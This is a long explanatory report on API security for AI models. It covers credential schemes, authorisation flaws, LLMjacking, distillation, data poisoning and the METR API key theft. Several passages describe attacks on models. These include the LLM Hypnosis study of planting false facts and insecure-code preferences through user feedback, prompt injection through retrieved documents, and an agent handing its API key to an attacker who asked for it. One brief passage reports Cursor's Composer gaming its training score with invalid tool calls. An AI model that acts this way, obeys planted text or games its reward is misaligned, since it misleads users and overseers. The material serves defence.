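# Securing APIs for AI models and their connections to live data

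## What an AI API exposes and how models connect to data

An application programming interface, or API, lets one program send requests to another. A weather app, for example, uses an API to send a location to a weather company's computers and get a forecast back. Most businesses use AI models in the same way. The model runs on its provider's machines, and the customer's software sends it text over the internet and receives text in return. An endpoint is a network address where an API accepts requests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has separate endpoints for conversations, file uploads and large batches of work.

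This arrangement keeps the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, on the provider's servers. But anyone with an internet connection can reach those servers, so the provider has to decide whether to answer each request. Models also make requests to read documents and databases while they work, and the systems that train them fetch data from stores that other people can change.

### One request, step by step

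Suppose a law firm has built a tool that summarises contracts. When a lawyer uses it, the firm's software, called the client, sends a request over an encrypted connection. The request contains the contract, the name of the model to use and a credential. According to Anthropic's *API overview*, the credential for Claude is either an API key, which is a long secret string that works for anyone who holds it, or a short-lived access token.

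A request to an AI API arrives at a gateway. *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2025), published by the US standards agency NIST, describes a gateway as a service that hosts many APIs, matches each request to its endpoint, applies the rules for that endpoint and passes the request to a server that can do the work. A request that is too large may not get that far. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* gives a limit of 128 megabytes for a conversation request, and Cloudflare, a company that handles internet traffic for other businesses, rejects larger requests before they reach Anthropic's API servers.

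The server next authenticates the caller, which means checking who is calling. If the firm's key has expired or been revoked, the client gets error 401. Authorisation is a separate check on what an authenticated caller may do. A caller with a valid key but no permission for what it requested gets error 403. A stolen key can pass authentication because the server checks the key, not who is using it. Authorisation then determines how much the thief can reach.

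Chandramouli and Butcher describe three ways authorisation goes wrong. The check may be missing, so any logged-in caller can open any file. It may be incorrect, because the software looks up the wrong user, permission or file. Or it may be insufficient, as when a caller is allowed to open a record that also contains debugging notes meant only for staff.

They also want every service to check the identities of both the calling software and the person behind it. In the example, the only credential Anthropic's servers receive is the law firm's, so the firm's own software has to determine which lawyer pressed the button and whether that lawyer may read this contract.

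Anthropic limits a customer's requests per minute, tokens per minute (a token is a word or a piece of one) and monthly spending. A client that exceeds these limits gets error 429. Customers can also set lower spending limits for themselves.

The request then passes through two machines. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes an API server, which turns the text into tokens and runs most of the logic around the request, and an inference server, which runs the model on specialised chips. Both must handle the customer's text in readable form, but only the inference server receives the model's weights.

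The API returns the summary to the law firm with one identifier for the request and another for the firm's account, and the request is logged. Chandramouli and Butcher's minimum log entry records the time, the client, the endpoint and whether the request succeeded. With these details, an investigator can trace, at least in outline, what someone did with a stolen key. Because the minimum entry omits prompts, it is not enough to detect a customer whose prompts, taken together, amount to copying the model.

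### What an attacker can gain without the weights

Running a large model costs money, and the owner of the credential gets the bill. LLMjacking is the unauthorised use of someone else's access to paid AI models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) covers the resulting trade, which has cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars in fraudulent charges. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) relays Google's figures for the worst cases, which were more than $100,000 in a single day and as much as $1 million before anyone cut off the access. A sudden bill does not prove theft, because organisations often overuse expensive AI APIs by accident, as Chandramouli and Butcher note. A hard spending limit caps the loss in either case, even before anyone has worked out the cause.

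A model's answers are valuable to competitors, who can use them to train their own models. This technique is called distillation, and labs routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Distilling someone else's model against the terms of service takes a great many requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each of those requests could pass authentication, authorisation and the usage limit, so distillation is hard to stop with a gateway that checks requests one at a time.

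An AI API can also expose data that other customers have sent. Their prompts pass through the provider's servers in readable form, and the files they upload stay in storage. If an authorisation check is missing, an intruder can reach that storage without using the model. Anthropic has been researching a design that would keep customers' text encrypted except inside a small, verified part of the system, though in its post it describes the work as early and doesn't promise a product.

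Some models are off limits to most callers. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and is available to all users. Mythos is available only to organisations in those fields that apply through a verification programme. An authorisation failure that lets an outsider use Mythos is therefore a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because the outsider gains abilities that Fable's safeguards are meant to withhold, without needing access to the weights.

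### Who connects

Customers are the largest group of callers, and providers build the public gateway for them. Partners are fewer but often have wider access. They include cloud companies that resell a model, evaluators who test it for dangerous abilities or flaws, and contractors who do part of the provider's work. Evaluators and contractors may need to use a model before its release or with some safeguards off, and they often work on computers that the provider does not control.

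When a cloud company resells access to a model, it takes over some of the checks. Amazon operates Amazon Bedrock and Google operates Vertex AI, which both offer Claude, while Anthropic operates Claude Platform on AWS and Claude in Microsoft Foundry. All four use the cloud company's identity system for authentication. Investigators may therefore have to combine records from two companies. On Claude Platform on AWS, for instance, each response has two identifiers, one for looking up the request in Amazon's log and one for Anthropic's support staff.

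The provider's own training jobs, monitoring systems and staff tools also call APIs. Chandramouli and Butcher point out that internal callers often reach a service directly, without passing through a gateway. Engineers may set up an endpoint for testing and never submit it for security review, or leave an old one running after it has been replaced. Chandramouli and Butcher recommend zero trust, in which every service checks every caller, whether or not the caller is inside the organisation's network.

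### Three live data connections

A live data connection is a link through which a model or its training system reads from a store whose contents can change. The link can suffer a breach of confidentiality, in which someone reads data they have no right to read, or a breach of integrity, in which someone changes data they have no right to change. *AI Data Security* (2025), written by the US National Security Agency with partner agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, defines the integrity of data in transit as the degree to which it has "verifiably not been changed unexpectedly". The word "verifiably" matters because an owner cannot rely on a dataset if nobody can check whether it has changed, even if it is in fact untouched. The two breaches need different defences, because a test for tampering will not detect a thief who copies a dataset and leaves every file as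 it was.

The most familiar connection is data fetched for a training run. A training system downloads text, images or code from the developer's own storage, from a supplier or from the open web. A breach of confidentiality exposes this collection, which may include personal records, licensed material or a company's private code. In data poisoning, which is a breach of integrity, an attacker alters the training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Deleting the bad records afterwards does not repair a model that has already learned from them, and the NSA guidance warns that the damage can pass to other models built on top of it. The guidance recommends that organisations protect the data when they take it in and for as long as they keep it. It also recommends that they inspect a dataset before accepting it, sign it digitally on acceptance and record each later change as a new entry.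 A signature can show that a file is the one the curator approved, but it will still match if the file was poisoned before approval.

Some developers also update models continually from user traffic. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this with its coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's sessions, turns their reactions into a score, adjusts the weights to raise that score, runs tests and, if the results are good, releases the new version. This is unusual. Writing about an earlier model, Cursor observed that most providers train on fixed datasets or use paid labellers, and release a new model every few months.

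When a model is continually updated, its users become a source of training data. A breach of confidentiality would expose what they typed, possibly including their employers' source code. An attacker can compromise the data's integrity without breaking in, because an ordinary account can send feedback. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who can only write prompts and vote the model's answers up or down. To find the most such training could change, they first did something this attacker could not, placing poisoned examples directly in the training set, where they made up 10% of 2,000 examples. The model chose the planted falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice trials and gave it in answer to 93% of open questions, while its score on a short test of general knowledge fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. The researchers then showed that prompts and votes alone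 could plant false facts, invented financial news and a preference for insecure code, with hundreds of interactions.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to a commercial product. Hillel and colleagues trained small models, of about seven billion parameters, on simulated feedback, whereas Cursor uses far more traffic and scores different signals, such as whether a user keeps an edit. However, the test score stayed steady, so a developer who checks each new version only for a general loss of ability could release a poisoned one. Composer has also learned unwanted behavior without an attacker. Cursor's system at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, and Composer learned to make such calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a low score. Under the NSA guidance, developers would hold user feedback to the same security standards as any other training data.

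The last connection is retrieval, which fetches documents or records at the moment of use and adds them to the model's input. The law firm's tool might look up earlier contracts before it summarises a new one. Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, so a correction to a document takes effect the next time the tool fetches it. The tool breaches confidentiality if it shows a lawyer a file from a case that the lawyer isn't allowed to see. The cause is often what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program with wide access that someone tricks into using that access on their behalf. Chandramouli and Butcher suggest splitting such a program into parts that each hold a single credential. The retrieval service also has to check the user's permissions for each document, not only its own.

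A breach of integrity in retrieval means that someone has altered a document the model will read, which makes the answers that draw on it wrong. Worse, the document may contain a prompt injection, which is text written so that the model treats it as an instruction. If the model can also send messages or open other files, the injected text may lead it to pass on private data, causing a breach of confidentiality as well.

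### The standard controls

In *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool*, Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues (2026) compiled the usual defences for RAND, a US research organisation. The entries below come from the parts of the guide on models in use, and from RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* and *Securing the AI Lifecycle*.

| Control | Where it helps |
|---|---|
| A separate API token for each application, with the least access it needs | Limits what one stolen token can open |
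| Encryption and access controls for keys, credentials and certificates | Makes credentials harder to steal |
| Firewalls, gateways and separated networks | Keeps callers away from services they have no reason to reach |
| Encryption of data in transit | Protects requests, responses and fetched data from interception |
| Strict checks on inputs | Filters out harmful or sensitive material before the model reads it |
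| Limits on the model's own access to internal services | Contains the damage if a document misleads the model |
| Monitoring and regular audits of use | Reveals misuse by callers with valid credentials |
| Review of every change to training data, code and settings | Makes poisoning harder to hide |

Few security engineers would disagree with the list, but its entries are broad, and an organisation can adopt most of them and still be vulnerable to some attacks. Input checks, for example, would have done little against the poisoned feedback that Hillel and colleagues studied, because every vote was valid and came from a valid user.

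Asking who is calling, what they may do and how much they may use helps to find the security gap behind an intrusion. A correctly configured gateway can enforce rules on all three, but it cannot establish whether the data can be trusted, because an approved caller within its limits may still deliver a file that someone else has altered.

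## How callers prove who they are: keys, tokens and certificates

Some stolen credentials work for anyone, anywhere, until somebody cancels them. Others expire within minutes or work only with a second secret that stays on the owner's computer.

Suppose that at noon on a Monday, an intruder copies the credential that the law firm's contract-summarising tool uses to call its model. The firm notices at 9 a.m. on Tuesday, when an accountant opens the bill, and an engineer then cancels the credential. What the intruder can do in those 21 hours depends on the authentication scheme the firm chose.

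### API keys

The provider's server makes an API key by generating a long random number and writing it as letters and digits, usually after a fixed prefix. Anthropic's keys start with "sk-ant-api". The prefix is not secret, and it helps scanning software recognise a key pasted into public code.

A careful provider stores a hash of each key instead of the key itself, so someone who steals the table of hashes still has no working key. A hash is the output of a function that always turns the same key into the same short string and that nobody can feasibly reverse. When a request arrives, the server hashes the key it received and looks for a match among the stored hashes to find the account and its permissions. The comparison should take equally long whether or not the first characters match, since an attacker could otherwise learn about the stored value by timing the replies.

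Guessing a random 256-bit key is hopeless because there are 2^256 possibilities, or about 1.2 × 10^77. An attacker trying a trillion keys a second, far more than any provider's servers would answer, would need about 1.8 × 10^57 years on average to find a particular key. Even if a billion customers had keys and any one of them would do, the search would take more than 10^48 years.

Stealing a key is much easier, because it is a single string that people paste into code, settings files and chat messages. Google's *API Key Management and Security* says that keys "offer a low level of protection". PPC Land's *Google API keys hiding in plain sight now unlock Gemini AI* reports a scan of 250,000 apps by the mobile security firm Quokka, which found Google keys written into the code of 39.5% of them. Anyone can take an Android app apart with free tools and read such a key.

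Many of those keys were never meant to be secret. For years Google used the same kind of key to identify projects publicly, such as on a web page with a map, and to guard paid services. When a developer switched on the API for Gemini, Google's AI model, in an old project, the project's public map key could start to work for Gemini as well. Even perfect random generation and hashing would not have prevented this, because the keys were already public. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 exposed keys that had gained this access. One developer reported $82,000 in charges within 48 hours of a theft.

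If the law firm uses a key with no expiry date, the intruder can do everything the key permits, from any computer, until 9 a.m. on Tuesday. The developer Truffle Security described was losing about $1,700 an hour. At that rate, the bill would come to roughly $36,000. If the intruder spent slowly enough that the accountant didn't notice, the access could last for years.

An expiry date limits that. According to Anthropic's *Authentication*, a customer creating a key can set it to expire after 3 hours, 1 day, 7 days, 30 days or a custom period, or choose "Never". An organisation can also set a maximum, which removes the "Never" option. Ownership also affects how long a key works. Anthropic's older workspace keys keep working after the employee who created them leaves. Its newer keys act as a particular person or a service account (an identity for a program), and stop working when the organisation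 removes that person or account.

### Signed requests

A client can prove its identity by signing each request with a secret key, which never crosses the network. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, calls its version of this method Signature Version 4. The client uses the key to compute a signature from the main parts of the request, including its address, the time and a hash of its contents, and sends the signature with the request. AWS can work out the same secret, so it repeats the calculation and compares the results. If anyone has changed those parts in transit, the signatures will differ and AWS will refuse the request. It also refuses most requests whose timestamp is more than about five minutes old.

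An intruder who copies a signed request at noon can resend it unchanged until about 12:05. Copying the secret key is far worse, because the intruder can then sign any request the firm is allowed to make. AWS therefore also issues signing keys that expire after a set time.

Amazon Bedrock's short-term keys are made with a signature but used like API keys. AWS's *API keys for Amazon Bedrock* describes such a key as a web address that the customer signs in advance. Anyone who holds the key can send new requests with it. It expires after 12 hours or when its creator's session ends, whichever comes first, which limits how long a thief could use it. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock API keys work* adds that the key carries its creator's permissions and works only in the AWS Region (group of data centres) where it was made.

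### OAuth and signed tokens

OAuth is best known for letting a user give one service access to their data on another. A program acting on its own behalf can use a simpler form called client credentials. The program sends an identifier and a client secret to an authorisation server, which checks them and returns an access token. The program then attaches the token to each API request, so the API never sees the client secret.

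The token is often a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short text that holds statements, called claims, and a signature over them. The API has to check each of the following.

| Part of the token | What it contains | What could happen if the API skipped the check |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The server that made the token | An attacker could set up a server and issue tokens from it |
| Subject | The program or person the token stands for | The API could not tell the contract tool from the firm's other software |
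| Audience | The service the token is for | Another service that received a token could reuse it here |
| Expiry | The time when the token stops working | A copied token would work forever |
| Scope | The actions the token permits | A token for reading could also delete |
| Signature | Proof that the issuer wrote the rest | An attacker could edit every other field |

To check the signature, the API reads the signing key's label from the token's header and fetches the matching public key from the issuer. A public key cannot create signatures, so an attacker who took over the API could not use that key to forge tokens.

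Suppose the firm's authorisation server issued a one-hour token at noon. An intruder who copies the token can use it from anywhere until 1 p.m. If the intruder copies the client secret instead, they can keep requesting new tokens until 9 a.m. on Tuesday, and the last of them may work until 10 a.m. The client secret is as dangerous as an API key, though the client sends it only to the authorisation server, so it passes through fewer programs and logs.

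An API can verify a signed token without asking the issuer, so it may accept one that the issuer has withdrawn. Microsoft tells customers to cut off a caller by removing its role or disabling its account, but notes that tokens already issued work until they expire. An API key, by contrast, stops working as soon as the provider's server can no longer find its hash. A long-lived signed token would last like an API key but be harder to cancel.

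### Mutual TLS

In an ordinary connection over TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, only the server proves its identity. It presents a certificate, a file in which a certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to a particular name. Under mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate and signs part of the opening exchange with the matching private key. The server checks that signature and follows the chain of certificates back to an authority it trusts. The private key stays on the client's computer, like the secret behind a signed request.

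OpenAI uses mutual TLS in addition to keys and tokens. According to OpenAI's *Mutual TLS*, the customer uploads the certificate of an authority it trusts, then activates it for one project or the whole organisation. Each request then needs both an accepted client certificate and the usual key or token. The uploaded certificate has no effect until it is activated, so an administrator who only uploads it may wrongly believe that mutual TLS is being enforced.

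If the intruder at the law firm has copied only the API key, the intruder's requests fail. But many programs keep the private key in a file, and an intruder who can read the API key can often read that file too. With both keys, the intruder can use the API from anywhere. Asking the firm's certificate authority to revoke the certificate would not stop this, because OpenAI does not check lists of revoked certificates. The firm has to cancel the API key, change the rules on which certificates OpenAI accepts, or deactivate the trusted authority. Deactivating the authority would also lock out every other program with a certificate from it.

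### Tokens tied to a private key

An API can use mutual TLS and access tokens together without linking them. Two Internet Engineering Task Force standards, published as numbered documents called RFCs, define how to link them.

Under RFC 8705, the authorisation server puts a hash of the client's certificate inside the access token. The API hashes the certificate from the current connection and checks that the two hashes match. Under RFC 9449, the client makes its own key pair instead of using a certificate, and the authorisation server puts a hash of the public key in the token. The client signs a new proof with its private key for each request. The proof covers the request's type and address, the time and the token, and includes an identifier that the API can remember to reject a second use. This method suits companies whose gateway ends the encrypted connection before the request reaches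 the API, since the API may never see the client's certificate.

Under either standard, a token copied at noon is useless without the private key.

OpenAI lets a customer exchange a certificate for a short-lived token, but does not tie the token to that certificate. The customer has to present a certificate again when using the token, and according to OpenAI's *Configure workload identity federation with X.509 certificates*, any certificate that meets the customer's current rules will do. Suppose the law firm has issued certificates to its contract tool and to a less important billing program, and OpenAI accepts both. An intruder who controls the billing program could use a token stolen from the contract tool, which would fail if the token were certificate-bound. OpenAI's arrangement works just as well against an outsider who has no certificate.

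### Workload identity federation

Every scheme so far requires the firm to store a secret, whether an API key, a client secret or a private key. Workload identity federation removes the need to store one for the model provider. A cloud platform already tracks which program is running on which of its machines, and can issue the program a signed identity token. The program then exchanges that token for an access token from the provider.

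OpenAI uses the RFC 8693 standard to exchange a program's identity token for an access token. The program sends its identity token and specifies the service account it will act as. According to *Workload identity token exchange*, OpenAI checks the token's signature, issuer, audience and expiry, then compares its claims with rules the customer has written. OpenAI issues an access token only if exactly one active rule for that service account matches. The access token lasts for an hour at most and expires no later than the identity token. To get another, the program has to repeat the exchange.

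Those rules need to be written carefully. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* gives an example using GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on code stored at GitHub. A rule that accepts any job from a given repository accepts jobs from every branch, including branches with code that no one has reviewed. The rule in the example therefore also requires jobs to come from the main branch, because teams normally review changes before adding them there.

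Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes a similar exchange under a related standard, RFC 7523. Customers can set an access token to last from one minute to 24 hours. The default is an hour, and the guided set-up suggests ten minutes. Anthropic also caps the access token's life at twice the time left on the identity token. At $1,700 an hour, an intruder using a ten-minute token issued at noon would cost the law firm less than $300. With a 24-hour token, the intruder could still have access when the accountant opened the bill.

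An intruder might instead copy the identity token and try to exchange it before the firm does. By default, Anthropic accepts an identity token only once if it carries a unique identifier, so the second exchange fails. If the intruder gets there first, the firm's failed exchange leaves an error in the authentication history. That error could alert the firm to the theft, but the firm might not investigate it, because a program that restarts and presents an old token causes the same error.

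### What the intruder gains

The table assumes that the firm has set no restrictions on network addresses and that it cancels the credential at 9 a.m. on Tuesday.

| Copied at noon on Monday | What the intruder can do | From where | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key with no expiry date | Everything the key permits | Anywhere | 9 a.m. Tuesday |
| Bedrock short-term key made at noon | Everything its creator may do in Bedrock | Anywhere, but only in one AWS Region | Midnight at the latest |
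| One signed request | Repeat that request unchanged | Anywhere | About 12:05 p.m. |
| Permanent signing key | Sign any request the firm may make | Anywhere | 9 a.m. Tuesday |
| OAuth client secret | Obtain new access tokens | Anywhere | 9 a.m. Tuesday, plus the life of the last token |
| One-hour access token issued at noon, by OAuth or federation | Everything the token permits | Anywhere | 1 p.m. |
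| API key alone, where the API also requires a certificate | Nothing | Nowhere | Not applicable |
| API key and the client's certificate and private key | Everything the key permits | Anywhere | 9 a.m. Tuesday |
| Token tied to a private key, without that key | Nothing | Nowhere | Not applicable |

An intruder who controls the firm's server, rather than one who has only copied something from it, can use whatever the contract tool can use and get new tokens as the old ones expire.

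### What an authenticated caller may do

Scopes are one way to limit what a stolen credential permits. In OpenAI's federation rules, an administrator can list the permissions a token will carry. The list can only reduce what the service account already has, and a program cannot ask for more when it requests the token. If the administrator writes no list, OpenAI adds no restriction. Anthropic's default scope gives a federated token the same access as a workspace API key. A firm that moves from keys to federation and accepts these defaults will reduce how long a thief has access, but not what the thief can do with it.

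Microsoft separates managing a service from using it. In Foundry, its platform for AI models, one role lets developers send requests to models already deployed, while other roles let them deploy models or replace keys. The contract tool needs only the first role. These roles apply to callers who sign in through Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service. But a Foundry API key gives full access to its resource, and an administrator cannot limit it to a particular user or action.

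Where a key's permissions can't be narrowed, using a separate key for each project gives some of the same protection. If the law firm has one key for its contract tool and another for a research assistant, it can cancel the first without interrupting the second, and it can tell from the two bills which key the thief had. Google Cloud's *Securing Your Gemini and Google API Keys* recommends creating each key in a project that serves no other purpose. This would have been enough in the map-key cases, because nobody would have switched on Gemini in a project that contained only a map.

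Administrative keys need the most protection, but some of the tools for protecting them are among the weakest. According to Anthropic's *Create an Admin API key*, Claude Console customers cannot choose scopes for an admin key, and each key works on every endpoint that accepts admin keys. OpenAI does not let federated tokens call its administrative endpoints, so customers need an admin API key to automate administrative work. A company could therefore replace every ordinary key with short-lived tokens and still have a powerful static key.

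#### Checks on each object

A caller with the right scope may still ask for somebody else's file. Suppose the contract tool stores its summaries on a server, and a client of the firm opens number 4,071. If the server checks only that the client has logged in and may read summaries, the client can change the number to 4,072 and read the summary of another company's contract. To prevent this, the server has to check on every request that the caller owns the object. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software flaws, ranks this missing check first in its 2023 list for APIs and calls it "broken object level authorization".

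RAND lists monitoring, strict input checks, and firewalls and gateways as defenses against this flaw. These can help to detect or slow an attack, but they do not check whether the user is allowed to see a particular contract. A request for number 4,072 is well formed and comes from a valid user, and a gateway usually has no information about whose contract it is, so only the service that holds the records can make that check.

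Long random identifiers are hard to guess, but they leak through shared links and logs, so the server still has to check whether the caller may access the object. It also helps if a refusal doesn't reveal whether the object exists. When a caller asks the Claude API for a workspace it may not use, Anthropic returns the same "not found" error as for a workspace that does not exist, so a thief cannot use the errors to learn which workspaces a customer has.

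#### Limits on where requests come from

An allowlist of network addresses restricts a key that the table lists as usable from "anywhere" to the firm's own network. Anthropic and Google both let customers restrict keys this way. For a small company with one server at a fixed address, an allowlist may be the easiest protection to add, because it needs no change to the software. It works less well for programs that run on cloud machines with changing or shared addresses, and it doesn't stop an intruder who sends requests through the firm's own server. Restrictions by website are weaker still. Abbi Labs' *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?* points out that a script can fake the header that names the website.

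A private endpoint gives the customer a route to the API that avoids the public internet. Microsoft's version, Private Link, works with both API keys and Entra ID tokens. OpenAI also offers a private route through Microsoft's Azure cloud, but customers cannot combine it with mutual TLS certificate checks.

### What the providers offer in late 2026

All five large providers still accept some form of API key, and all five have an alternative that expires sooner.

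| Provider | Keys | Short-lived credentials | Further controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | API keys | Federation, with a token of up to an hour in exchange for an identity token or certificate | Mutual TLS, address allowlists, a private route through Azure |
| Anthropic | Keys owned by a person or service account, plus older workspace keys | Federation, with tokens of one minute to 24 hours; one-hour tokens for Apple apps | Address allowlists, a maximum life for keys |
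| Google | "Auth keys" tied to a service account, which replace standard keys | Google Cloud access tokens on Vertex AI | Restrictions by API, address, website or app |
| Amazon | Long-term Bedrock keys | Temporary signing keys, and Bedrock keys of up to 12 hours | Policies on who may create or use a key, and for how long |
| Microsoft | Foundry keys | Entra ID tokens | Roles, Private Link, a policy that switches keys off |

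Google is changing the most. Its new auth keys act as a service account and work only for the Gemini API by default, and Google says it can quickly block any that its systems find in public. These keys fix the fault in the map keys, but a thief can still use a stolen one until Google or the key's owner notices. Google also leaves requests made with auth keys out of the service account's usage metrics, where an administrator might look for misuse.

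Google began rejecting unrestricted standard keys on 19 June 2026 and planned to reject all standard keys in September. It may have missed the September date. Abbi Labs, which sells scans for leaked keys, has a guide updated on 29 November that mentions only the rejection of unrestricted keys.

Amazon, by contrast, added API keys to Bedrock, which had relied on signed requests. Wiz's *A new type of long-lived key on AWS* expressed surprise that AWS had introduced another long-lived credential after years of building short-lived ones. AWS recommends the long-term keys only for trying out Bedrock. In September 2025, it gave administrators control over which kinds of key their staff can create and how long the keys last (AWS, 2025). One sample policy in AWS's *API keys* sets a maximum of 90 days, and another bans both short-term and long-term keys. Microsoft likewise lets an organisation turn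 off key access for a whole group of services.

Anthropic's tokens for Apple apps address the problem Quokka's scan found. An app on a customer's phone can't store a key safely, so developers usually keep the key on their own server and send requests through that server. An installed app can instead use Apple's App Attest service to prove that it is a genuine copy. Anthropic then gives the device a token that works only for conversation requests.

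### Should API keys go?

A strong argument for replacing long-lived credentials is that thieves find many of them in old code, published apps and forgotten settings files, often long after someone put them there. A one-hour token in the same place would almost always have expired, a point Wiz makes about short-lived credentials in general. This protection does not require developers to become more careful.

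Certificates, however, are a poor alternative for small developers. To use mutual TLS with OpenAI, a customer needs a certificate and private key for each program, an authority to issue them, and a plan for renewing them. When the authority's certificate changes, the customer has to run the old and new ones side by side, update every program, test them all and only then remove the old one. A mistake can lock the customer out of its own service, so OpenAI advises starting with a project that does not matter much. Providers seem to expect few customers to use certificates. xAI's *mTLS Authentication* describes mutual TLS as an enterprise feature that customers have to request from support.

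Federation is much less of a burden if a developer's software already runs on a large cloud platform or on GitHub Actions, because the platform issues the identity token and the provider's software library handles the exchange and renewal. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* gives a two-person startup as an example. A developer who rents a plain server from a small hosting company may have no platform to issue the token. OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, limits federation to its Business and Enterprise plans, according to its *Workload identity federation*. For developers in either situation, an API key with an expiry date, an address allowlist and a low spending limit is a reasonable choice.

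A half-finished move to federation can leave a company no safer. Anthropic's software library checks for an API key before it tries federation, so a program with both will keep using the key, and everything will appear to work. Anthropic tells customers to remove the key from wherever a program might find it, check which credential the program now uses, and then delete the key. A company that skips the last step still has a permanent key that a thief could find. A program that needs a static cloud password to obtain its identity token creates a similar risk, and Anthropic warns that a long-lived secret earlier in the chain can undermine the whole arrangement.

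Neither short-lived tokens nor tokens tied to a private key stop an intruder who controls the firm's server. The intruder can request a new token whenever the old one expires and have the server sign whatever is needed with the private key.

Short-lived tokens limit what an intruder can do after breaking into a server, even if the intruder can obtain tokens while there. An intruder could copy an API key in a few seconds and keep using it from another computer, even after the firm rebuilt the server from scratch. With short-lived tokens, the intruder has to keep returning to the server for new ones, which creates more chances of discovery, and rebuilding the server ends the access within about an hour. This protection works only if the intruder can't take whatever the server uses to obtain tokens. A private key in an ordinary file can be copied, but a hardware chip can prevent this by signing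 with the key without releasing it. OpenAI supports keys held this way in at least its Java library.

While the intruder remains on the server, the damage depends on what the contract tool is allowed to do. If the tool's service account can only send conversation requests in one project with a daily spending limit of $200, the intruder can do no more than that through that account.

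## Stolen customer keys: the METR theft and the resale market

METR is a research organisation that measures what AI models can do and tests some of them for their developers before release. In March 2026, someone stole one of its API keys, which had no spending limit, and used it for three weeks. The usage would have cost a paying customer about $600,000. In its August account of the theft, METR (2026) also described a near-miss in May, when a fault in one of its public websites could have exposed unpublished test results.

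### How the attacker got the key

A METR researcher was running AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out long tasks) on a personal server rented from Amazon. The server was deliberately open to the internet, with a Google login in front of it. It held an API key for METR's general account, which covers models that anyone can buy access to.

An AI had written the web app on the server from plain-language instructions, a practice called vibe coding. The app's login check failed open, meaning that the app let everybody in when the check stopped working. The fault gave no warning, and the agents were open to the public for several days. If the app had failed closed, it would have locked everybody out, including the researcher, who would then have had a reason to fix it. Opening the address in a browser that wasn't signed in would have revealed the problem.

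METR suspects that the attacker found the site by searching public lists of new websites for names that suggested AI agents. Certificate authorities publish the certificates they issue, so an address that nobody has advertised is still easy to find. The attacker asked one of the agents for its API key and got it, then added a login credential to the server to come back later.

The model's developer checked only that the key was valid. An address allowlist would have made the key useless on the attacker's own machines, although the attacker could still have sent requests through the researcher's server. If a separate machine had held the key and attached it to the agents' outgoing requests, the agents would have had no key to reveal.

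One of METR's precautions did work. METR sorts its data and credentials by sensitivity, so this researcher had no access to the keys for unreleased models, for models without their usual safeguards, or for models' hidden reasoning. METR and its security consultants found no sign that the attacker had taken anything except the one key. The theft was large, but the attacker got only the kind of access that any customer could buy.

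### Three weeks without an alarm

The $600,000 averages about $28,600 a day over 21 days. Most organisations would notice that on their next bill, but the developer had given METR free credits, so METR received no bill and had no budget to run out. The developer also offered no way to set a spending limit on that kind of key.

METR's staff were also used to high token usage, since evaluations use many tokens. Tests of unreleased models produce so many odd errors, including false rate-limit warnings, that more of them did not seem strange. METR's internal usage dashboard did not show all users the requests that had hit a rate limit, so a researcher who hit the limit could not easily see that somebody else was using up the allowance.

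Eventually METR realised that no evaluation could account for the increase and traced it to the server. It cut off all the researcher's access, shut the server down after three weeks of misuse, replaced every credential on it and wiped the researcher's laptop. Shutting down the server was as important as cancelling the key, because the attacker had a separate way into the server and could have taken any new key METR put there.

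METR has since tightened its rules on putting its credentials on personal machines and now requires a security review before researchers put an app online. It has also added spending alerts to keys where it can, reduced false alarms, made its credentials expire sooner, begun monitoring for unusual key use and hired a security lead. A review would probably have caught the broken login, and the alerts should help METR stop a theft sooner if the review fails to prevent it.

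### The near-miss in May

In early May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps for access to the most advanced models. The attackers used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses. They also tried passwords leaked from other services and sent phishing messages to staff.

At about the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a weakness of the kind they were looking for. Its website for reading published test transcripts included a read-only service that queried a database. The service returned public data by default, but a bug also gave access to unpublished results. Even those results should not have been sensitive, because the database was meant to hold only data from public models. By mistake, it also held some data that came from private models or contained hidden reasoning.

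A read-only service protects integrity, since callers cannot change anything, but it does not protect confidentiality. Confidentiality here depended on the default limit and on nobody putting the wrong records in the database, and both safeguards had failed.

An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. METR took the service offline and paid a reward. The attackers had sent some requests to the same endpoint, but METR found no evidence that they had discovered the bug. To get the sensitive transcripts, they would have had to find the bug, pick out the right records and download them without causing an error message, which METR considers highly unlikely. That inference is reasonable, but METR has since extended its logging of database queries, so its records from May were presumably less complete than they would be now.

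METR had switched this service off when the tip arrived, along with nearly everything else it offered to the public. A few days later it turned the service back on without noticing the bug. It now runs public applications in an environment separated from its internal systems. This protects data better than filtering queries, because a faulty filter can't expose data that isn't stored in that environment.

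### Public keys that opened Gemini

METR's key was always meant to be secret, but thousands of Google customers published theirs on Google's advice. *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, written by Leon for Truffle Security, describes the problem. Google told developers in its documentation to paste their Maps key into a web page, and it wrote in its security checklist for Firebase, a set of tools for building apps, that API keys are not secrets. This advice was sound as long as a key only identified the project to bill.

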